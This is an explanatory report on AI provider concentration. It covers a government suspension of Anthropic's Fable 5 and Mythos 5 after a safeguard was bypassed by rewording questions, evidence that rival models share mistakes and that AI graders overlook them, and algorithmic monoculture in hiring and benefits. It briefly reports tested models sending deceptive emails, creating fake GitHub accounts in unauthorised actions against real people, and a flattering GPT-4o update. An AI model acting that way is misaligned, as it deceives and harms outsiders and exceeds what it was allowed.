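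Anthropic restored access to Fable on its own services on 1 July, after training a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited somewhat longer. Fable now passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so a software company that had tested Fable on 11 June could not assume that its results still held in July. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

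### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. Opus 4.8, an older model than Fable, was probably good enough for many office tasks. It scored 45.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, compared with Fable's 53.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

But the switch to Opus 4.8 was not automatic. When Fable stopped, Willison's script received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8. A program that requested Fable by name would have failed until someone changed the name, unless its developer had built in a fallback. An agent halfway through a long job would have received the same error at its next request.

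Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check whether any of their software automatically adopted the newest model. Such software could have made a company dependent on Fable without anyone there choosing it. The law firm also warned that a replacement might need its own review, for example of how it handled confidential data.

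Few customers could have built much on a model that was three days old. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses spending data from American businesses, found that Fable made up only 6% of the tokens those businesses bought from Anthropic in the month after its return. If its share was similar in June, about 94% of their Claude use could continue as before.

Security firms had more to lose, because no other model matched Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said many companies were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers had equally good tools. American organisations on the approved list lost about two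 weeks of this work, and some foreign partners were still waiting for access at the end of June.

More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". These two complaints are hard to reconcile in Fable's case. If older models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic maintained, defenders could use those models instead. The complaint about defenders losing access is much stronger for Mythos 5, but there seems to be no public count of flaws that went unfixed because of the shutdown.

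### Whether customers left

The best weekly data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on yage.ai, calculates that Anthropic's share of tokens there rose from 19.1% to 20.7% in the week of Fable's release and fell to 17.6% by the last week of June. Over the same period, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took Anthropic's business.

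That conclusion is doubtful, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order at a tenth of Fable's price, and a cheap new model would have attracted users even without the order. The conclusion also depends on the starting week. Anthropic handled 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable's release, 19.1% of a total of about 24 trillion, and 5.6 trillion in the last week of June. Its use grew by more than a fifth between those weeks, though more slowly than the market.

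Broader figures show no lasting loss. Ramp's data imply that 42.4% of American businesses paid Anthropic in June. The share rose to 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. These figures don't capture companies that kept paying Anthropic but moved half their work elsewhere. The Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, according to Willison's summary of the article.

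There is also little sign that customers responded by keeping a second supplier. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on company card payments, found that the share of software companies and start-ups paying both Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 26.8% in June to 15.4% in July. This is only weak evidence against a rush to diversify, because the data are volatile and a few large customers can greatly change some of Slash's figures.

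### How well the order worked

People who want governments to control AI through a few chokepoints can point out that one letter to one company made a model unavailable everywhere within five hours. The government did not have to interfere with any chips, because Anthropic still controlled the model and could switch it off. A letter could not have made GLM-5.2 unavailable everywhere once people had downloaded it.

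It is less clear whether stopping Fable prevented much harm. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all could produce the exploit from Amazon's report. An attacker who lost access to Fable could have used one of those instead. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing body examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

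A commenter quoted in *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a post on LessWrong, defends the government's quick reaction. Anthropic had designed Fable to refuse even harmless-looking security questions, because most of them can help attackers as well as defenders. If simply rewording a question got past the refusal, the safeguard had failed, regardless of what the researchers found that way. Anthropic had also called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release, so officials had some reason to act before they knew how serious the failure was. This argument supports demanding a quick repair more strongly than it supports banning the model for every lawful user for 18 days.

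The shutdown would have done far more damage if the letter had covered every Claude model, because customers could not have fallen back on Opus 4.8. It would also have mattered more if it had come a year after Fable's release instead of three days after. The licence requirement named two models and did not depend on training compute, so the case does not test compute thresholds.

Foreign governments nevertheless took the order as a warning about depending on American AI. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that countries should "build out and diversify", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Ban Sparks Global Concern*. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. The yage.ai article describes Fugu as a small model that coordinates others, so its independence depends on whose models it uses.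 A ministry that replaces Claude with a model developed and hosted at home no longer has to worry that a US order will cut off its access, but the switch protects it from Claude's errors only if the new model doesn't make the same ones.

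## Whether models from different companies make the same mistakes

Studies since 2025 have found that rival companies' models share mistakes far more often than would happen by chance, though some of the figures probably overstate the problem. When models share mistakes, keeping more companies in the market does much less to prevent monoculture. For example, a second provider protects a hospital against the first one's outages as long as the two do not share a cloud, but it protects against wrong answers only if the two companies' models make different mistakes when reading patient records.

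### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so researchers look at their mistakes. Suppose two models answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and each gets 20 wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 4$ questions. If both are in fact wrong on 10, the correlation between their errors is

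$$\rho = \frac{0.10 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.38$$

Two models can both get a question wrong and still give different answers. Suppose two models miss the same 10 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. If they give the same wrong answer on 6 of the 10, their agreement when both are wrong is 60%. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would be expected to agree about 33% of the time.

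A hospital might run both models and have a person review each case where they disagree. The review would include 14 of the first model's 20 mistakes, ten where the second model is right and four where it is wrong in a different way. The other six would go unnoticed because both models give the same wrong answer. If the models' mistakes were independent, only one or two would go unnoticed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine these ideas in one score:

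$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. In the example, the models agree on 76 questions (70 that both get right and 6 where they give the same wrong answer), while independent models would agree on about 65. The score is therefore about 0.31, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

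### Evidence from tests with known answers

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

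On Helm, accuracy mattered more than ownership. Agreement was about 2 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company, and more than 13 points higher for pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, a shared company or base architecture mattered somewhat more than accuracy, but more accurate models still made more similar errors. One pair on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models, so a customer could have bought both to get variety and received almost none.

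Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes.

Those models are now old, but newer ones also share mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, on a mix of benchmarks. Errors were slightly less correlated between models from different companies. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families, compared with 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder benchmark.

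Errors overlapped less in everyday calculations. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested models from five companies on 500 such problems, and they got 45% to 63% right. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, and the models often went wrong in different ways. When asked what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly, three models gave three different wrong answers, all within $20 of the correct $53,892.27. A customer comparing them would have known that something was wrong, but not which answer, if any, was right.

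Choosing models for their differences helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared all 703 pairs of 38 models from 20 providers. They measured how well two models' answers compress together, since answers with a similar structure take less space as a pair. Pairs that differed more by this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. When groups of five models voted, the 200 most diverse of about 500,000 possible groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. That is a modest gain for such strict selection, and Tieman and Markou think it is small partly because today's models offer so little diversity.

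### When one model checks another

Many companies now have one AI model grade another's work. If the grading model makes the same mistake as the model it grades, it will mark the wrong answer as right. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B. The graders also gave higher scores to other companies' models when those models made mistakes similar to the graders' own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

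Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which made nine judges worth about 2.2. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, got the same 2.6 from 21 judges. Variety mattered more there, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

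When models are used to judge claims, choosing a more accurate model can help more than choosing a different one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether pairs of open-weight models accepted the same false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

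The arithmetic explains why. If each model accepts a quarter of false claims, the share that both accept is

$$0.25^2 + 0.36 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 13\%$$

Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate from 25% to 20% reduces it to 10%.

### Forecasts

The highest correlation between the errors of rival companies' models comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model that gave an event a 70% chance had an error of 0.7 if the event did not happen and −0.3 if it did. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro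 cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The 0.77 overstates how much the models' faults have in common, because every model's error depends on the same outcome. If two forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 0.7, even if 30% was the best possible estimate. But all three models also shared a bias toward "yes", overestimating its chance by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the site's own forecasters did much better. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so current models may differ.

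*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) suggests that models make more similar errors on unfamiliar events. The squared errors of Claude and Qwen models had a correlation of 0.32 for events before the end of their training data and 0.53 for later events. This may be because models hedge in similar ways when they lack relevant knowledge. If so, consulting a second model is least useful in new situations, even though customers may particularly want a second opinion then.

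### Answers with no single right version

Models also give similar answers to requests that have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, and the average similarity between different models was 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used some of the same phrases when describing a line of phone cases.

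*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores need a better baseline. Answers to the same request score about 70% even when they express quite different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Some convergence remained after the researchers allowed for this. In their own test of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

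People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be imitating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them. They found that different instructions, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, made the answers more varied, and changing instructions costs much less than adding a supplier.

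### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

The difficulty of the questions does not seem to explain most of the similarity in models' mistakes, although even models with nothing in common would fail together on questions that are hard for everyone. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had leading models judge which of two answers was better. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation between the models' errors.

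Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious problem, especially for studies of accurate models. In the same paper, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of cases correctly, with an error correlation of 0.56. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 4% of cases, independently, and 5% of the answer key is wrong. Where the key is wrong, both judges are usually right but are scored as making the same mistake. Their measured accuracy would be about 91% and their measured error correlation about 0.5, even though their real errors are uncorrelated.

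The same assumptions give a correlation of only about 0.1 between one of these judges and a weak one that is wrong a third of the time. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07 between leading and weaker models. They did test the effect of wrong labels, but on the weaker judges, whose many real mistakes outweigh a few wrong labels. Wrong labels could therefore account for part of the finding that better models err more alike, including on the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. The 5% is invented, however, so this does not show that Hossain and colleagues' result is false.

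Wrong answer keys cannot fully explain why models make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models' estimates of unknown quantities and found error correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 after limiting the influence of extreme cases. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average errors only slightly. The causes are harder to separate when the answer key is based on human opinion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge differed from human raters in the same places, but could not determine whether the cause was shared training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the raters.

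The question format can also affect how often every model fails. Chen found no question that every model got wrong among 130 multiple-choice science questions, but found 10 among 79 questions where the models had to write their own answers. Models can guess correctly on multiple-choice tests, so these tests may understate how often every model fails at open-ended work such as summarising a patient's record.

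### Why rival models might converge

Shared training data is the most obvious cause, since the leading developers all train on large parts of the public internet and their models can pick up the same human errors. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to be too optimistic or pessimistic on the same topics as the models, though the comparison covered only five topics.

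Developers may also train on text that other companies' models generated, deliberately or because so much of it is now online. A popular model's mistakes can then spread to its competitors. Jiang and colleagues mention this possibility but could not test it, because companies keep their training data secret. Compute rules could make this kind of training more common if they leave newcomers short of chips, since learning from a rival's answers takes less compute than discovering everything independently.

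Similar methods are a third possible cause of shared mistakes. Most developers use the same basic design, the transformer, and then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a common form of reinforcement learning, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

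No study has yet separated these causes. If shared data is the main cause, a new company that trains its models on the same internet data will add little variety, even if it is independently owned.

### What a second provider adds

| Problem with the first provider | Protection from a second |
|---|---|
| Outage, bankruptcy or legal order | Strong, if the second does not share the cause and has room for more customers |
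| Faulty update or server bug | Strong, if the fault lies in one company's own systems |
| Slip in a calculation | Good, because different wrong answers reveal the problem |
| Wrong judgement or misread fact | Roughly half of the mistakes exposed |
| Poor forecast of a new kind of event | Probably little |
| Unoriginal writing | Little; better instructions may help more |

The estimate of half assumes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient's record mentions an allergy, and two models that are each wrong 10% of the time. At Chen's correlation of 0.46 between families, both are wrong on

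$$0.1^2 + 0.46 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \approx 5\%$$

of records. The second model thus exposes about 49% of the first one's mistakes, and staff have to check the one record in ten on which the models disagree. A second model from the same family would expose about 42%, and a truly independent one 90%.

The hospital could instead pair its main model with a much weaker one, which would share fewer of its mistakes. If the second model were wrong a third of the time and its errors had the 0.07 correlation with the main model's that Hossain and colleagues measured, it would expose about 57% of the main model's mistakes. But the two models would disagree on about a third of all records, and few hospitals have the staff to check that many.

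## What happens to people when many institutions use one model

When several institutions use one model, the same person can receive the same wrong decision from all of them. The institutions can also end up worse off, even if the model is more accurate than what each of them used before.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for two firms that each hire one person. Each candidate has a true value that the firms cannot see. A firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm available to both firms. The two staffs make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

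In this example, one candidate is outstanding and two are ordinary. A firm's own staff rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Each ranks that candidate last the rest of the time. These percentages are invented. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own staff |
|---|---|---|
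| Firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 56% |
| Firm uses its own staff | 36% | 42% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate. If both had kept their own staff, each would have had a 42% chance. Each staff alone overlooks the candidate 40% of the time, but both staffs do so only $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of the time. The shared algorithm overlooks the candidate 20% of the time, and when it does, so do both firms.

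The general theorem has two conditions. Let $\pi$ and $\sigma$ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the values of the candidates that $\pi$ puts first and second. One condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0$$

One condition is that when the two rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is still better on average than the candidate just below. A firm that hires second then gains from having its own ranking, because its favourite is still available whenever the firms disagree. The other condition is that this firm does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. When both conditions hold, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the staff, that each firm would choose whatever its rival does, although the firms would hire better people if both relied on their staff.

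This happens only when the algorithm is moderately better than the staff, which in the example means an accuracy between 75% and 84%. Below 75%, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better with its own staff. Above 84%, the shared algorithm finds the outstanding candidate more often than two separate staffs do.

The loss in overall welfare from monoculture is often small. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated a loss of about 4% in a case with three candidates, and about 0.2% in one with three firms and four candidates. Under one standard model of ranking errors, there is no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there.

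The gap can be larger when there are many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with fewer jobs than applicants, in which every firm makes offers to people above a minimum score. If firms score independently, an applicant needs only one high score to get a job. The highest of many scores is a good guide to ability, so with enough firms almost all the jobs go to the strongest applicants. With a shared score, one bad estimate costs a strong applicant every job. (The result requires very large scoring errors to be rare. If they are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck.)

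Monoculture also has advantages for applicants in this model. Anyone with a high enough shared score gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite job, while applicants whom each firm scores independently often have to settle for a lower choice. Sending many applications, which tends to favour the wealthy, also helps less under a shared score. Peng and Garg note that US college applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

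### Measuring rejection by everyone

In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues measure outcome homogenization as a ratio. If $f_i$ is the share of people that institution $i$ rejects, then

$$H = \frac{\text{observed share rejected by all}}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_k}$$

If two firms each reject 30% of applicants, chance predicts that 9% will fail at both. An observed 18% gives a ratio of 2.

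The maximum ratio depends on the firms' rejection rates. Two firms that reject exactly the same people reach a maximum of about 3.3 if each rejects 30%, but only 1.25 if each rejects 80%. A high ratio also does not show that the rejections were mistaken, because accurate firms with similar needs would often agree.

To test the effect of shared data, the researchers trained models on German credit records and US census surveys. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance, either all on the same people's records or each on different people's records from the same dataset. Accuracy was nearly identical, but models trained on the same records usually failed the same individuals more often. The ratios for racial groups stayed close to 1, so an audit that compares only groups could miss a person whom every system fails.

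The results for shared foundation models were mixed. When the task was to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, models built on CLIP, which was trained on images and text, failed together less often than models trained from scratch. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that CLIP's broader training kept the models from learning quirks of those photographs. With the language model RoBERTa, adjusting 0.08% of the parameters for each task gave about as much uniformity as adjusting all of them. The share of parameters two systems have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together.

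*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft between 2020 and 2022. It compared three products for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, understanding spoken commands and judging whether a text is positive. On all 11 datasets, the three products failed together more often than chance predicts. On one set of spoken commands, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If those errors were independent, all three products would fail on 2.7% of commands, but they failed together on 12.9%, almost five times as often.

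Improvements did little for people whom every product failed. When a company improved its system, cases that both competitors also got wrong accounted for only about 10% of the gain, although they made up 27% of the mistakes the company could have corrected. One Amazon update fixed 78 of these cases and created 78 new ones.

Human experts also fail on the same cases. On 656 images of skin lesions, two board-certified dermatologists had more uniform results than two AI models. But the rate at which both models failed on the same image was 8.2 percentage points above chance for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest, while the dermatologists' results did not differ significantly by skin colour.

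### Evidence from hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real hiring algorithms, covers 4.2 million applications between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model for each job compares their play with that of at least 50 current employees. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, and most of these were probably rejected.

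Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% received no recommendation, while chance would predict about 3% at a rejection rate of 42%. Among those who applied for ten jobs, 4% received none. The researchers used each job's rejection rate to calculate what chance predicts, and they also found that more people than predicted were rejected for every job, at every number of applications.

The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejection by every employer was no more common than chance predicts, which they take as a sign that shared screening causes the excess. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment's designers made the résumés equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same applicants. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent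 employers would reject some of them repeatedly. The pymetrics data do not show how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs.

In a simulation, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But people apply for only a few jobs. If they chose among jobs that similar applicants had sought, they would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models decided independently.

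Language models from different companies can also exclude the same people. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open-weight models, each from a different developer, choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. With post-training, the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

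Most of the increase came from greater agreement about skills and experience, which employers presumably want. But post-training also lowered older applicants' chances in eight of the ten models. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35. The models were small enough to run on one chip and were given short profiles rather than full résumés, so the exact rates may not carry over to real hiring.

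### The moral objection and the fixed number of jobs

Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself. A person rejected by one employer for a silly reason can apply to another. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, they may all reject that person for the same silly reason. Equal treatment of groups does not prevent this, because an algorithm can have the same error rate for men and women and still misjudge the same individuals every time.

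Creel has since argued that people shut out in this way could reasonably object whenever a cheap alternative exists. She suggests that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past a screening algorithm is worth little to someone who does not get the job. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, monoculture changes who is left out and not how many. Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. If every ranking is equally likely, C's risk is the same under both systems:

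- With a shared ranking, C misses out only by coming third. That happens in two of the six possible rankings, or one in three.
- With separate rankings, there are $6 \times 6 = 36$ combinations. Firm 1 puts A first in two of its six rankings, and Firm 2 prefers B to C in three of its six, so C misses out in six combinations of this kind. C misses out in another six when Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. The total is 12 of 36, again one in three.

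The risks are equal only because the rankings are random. In the earlier example with one outstanding candidate, one person in three goes without a job under either system, but that person is the outstanding candidate 20% of the time with the shared algorithm and 16% with separate staffs.

Hedden and Raghavan also conclude that either a single shared algorithm or many different ones can be worse for a group, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a particular group than 90 firms' algorithms are to share that bias. But even someone whom every firm ranks second will have no job if each firm hires a different favourite. The results of Bone and colleagues suggest that many algorithms may share a bias against older people, who would then lose under both systems.

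Another objection is that a shared algorithm gives each person either a 0% or a 100% chance of being selected, while separate algorithms give most people some chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that spreading chances is not always fairer. If two candidates' merits called for chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the better one would come closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

They also consider whether monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year. They argue that a good algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also keep excluding the same person. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top candidate. B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still gets no job.

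This shows that separate algorithms can exclude people for a long time, but not that they do so as often as a shared one. Pymetrics reused applicants' game results for 330 days, so one bad performance could count against someone for most of a year. Long unemployment can damage people's health and make them harder to employ, so the harm may grow even if the number of unemployed people stays the same.

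### Credit and benefits

Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to lending, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. The argument is less convincing for lending than for jobs, since a bank that refuses a borrower can buy government bonds instead of lending to someone else. Banks may also lend to everyone who scores above a fixed minimum. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed minimum score, more people would get jobs when firms used separate algorithms than when they shared one.

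Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If they share a model, 10% of reliable borrowers cannot get a loan from any of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 0.1%. However, separate models also give loans to more people who would default. If each bank refuses 90% of these people, 10% get a loan under a shared model and 27% under three independent ones.

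Benefits are a clearer exception because a government normally has to pay everyone who qualifies, so refusing one valid claim does not free a place for another claimant. If the disability, housing and unemployment benefit offices all use the same model and it misreads a person's records, that person may lose all three payments. Separate models with the same error rates would make as many mistakes in total but spread them over more people, most of whom would still have other payments to live on.

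### Lost information and less exploration

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously than the exclusion argument. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms sharing one equally accurate estimate. Firms did slightly better still with an ensemble, which averaged all their estimates so that every hiring decision used all the available information.

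A shared system can also stop learning too early. If the first few graduates that a recruiting platform recommends from a small college do badly, it may stop recommending the college's graduates and never discover that most are good. Five platforms with separate records are unlikely to all have the same bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan proved a version of this for people who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick whichever looks better at the time. Over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than one group with shared information to gather enough evidence to identify the better option.

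Real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately trying options they are unsure about. Hiring also forces some exploration, because two firms cannot employ the same person at once. Separate systems still did better than an ordinary shared one in simulations of 200 hiring rounds. An ensemble that pooled the firms' initial information made better hires than the separate systems and revealed the best candidates about as well.

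An ensemble can in theory recover what monoculture loses, but someone has to keep producing the separate estimates. In the example with one outstanding candidate, a system that favoured anyone whom either firm's staff ranked first would find that candidate 84% of the time, but both firms would still have to pay their staff. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of an algorithm. They also assume in their simulations that the separate estimates have independent errors, so an ensemble of today's language models, which share many mistakes, would recover less of the loss.

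### Training models that fail different people

A vendor could instead give each client a separately trained model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a theoretical paper, examines whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. With plenty of data, the vendor can divide the records and train one model on each part. If each model has a 20% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, the probability that three such models all misjudge the applicant is $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$. But each part must be large enough to train an accurate model, so three models need about three times as much data as one.

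Training several models on the same data helps prevent joint failure if the mistakes come from random choices in training. Cohen and colleagues prove that the risk of all the models failing together can then fall exponentially with the number of models. Their proof requires a replicable training method, one that usually produces the same model from different samples if its random choices stay the same. The results apply to yes-or-no classifiers, and nobody has shown how far they carry over to large language models.

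Training more models on the same data does not help people who are missing from it. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has a certain unusual career. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody with that career ($0.999^{1000}$). If it includes nobody, a vendor could train a hundred models on it, and every employer using them might still reject all such applicants. The only reliable fix is to collect more data. With 5,000 applicants in the sample, the chance of including nobody with that career falls below 1%.

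## What oversight gains from fewer providers

A regulator can examine three AI companies more closely than it can examine thirty, and when a large company fixes or withdraws a model, it protects more people. But a regulator that oversees only a few companies depends on them more, and any gap in its tests affects more of the market.

### Fewer models to test

Suppose a thorough test of a leading model takes eight experts six weeks. An agency with 40 experts can then run about 43 tests a year. If three developers each release four models a year, the agency can test all 12 before release and still have time to check how the companies guard their models against theft. If twenty developers each release four, it can test only about half of the 80.

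In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects international oversight to focus on the five to ten largest companies, because almost nobody else could afford a leading training run. Nuclear inspectors have more companies to monitor. Each type of dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield acknowledges that the case weakens if better algorithms make powerful models much cheaper to train.

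In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including deceptive emails and fake accounts on the software site GitHub, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. By testing two models, the institute learned something about both of the leading suppliers to business. (It had also given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the inspection itself put outsiders at risk.)

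### Repair and recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o more flattering, and ChatGPT's users did not have to do anything.

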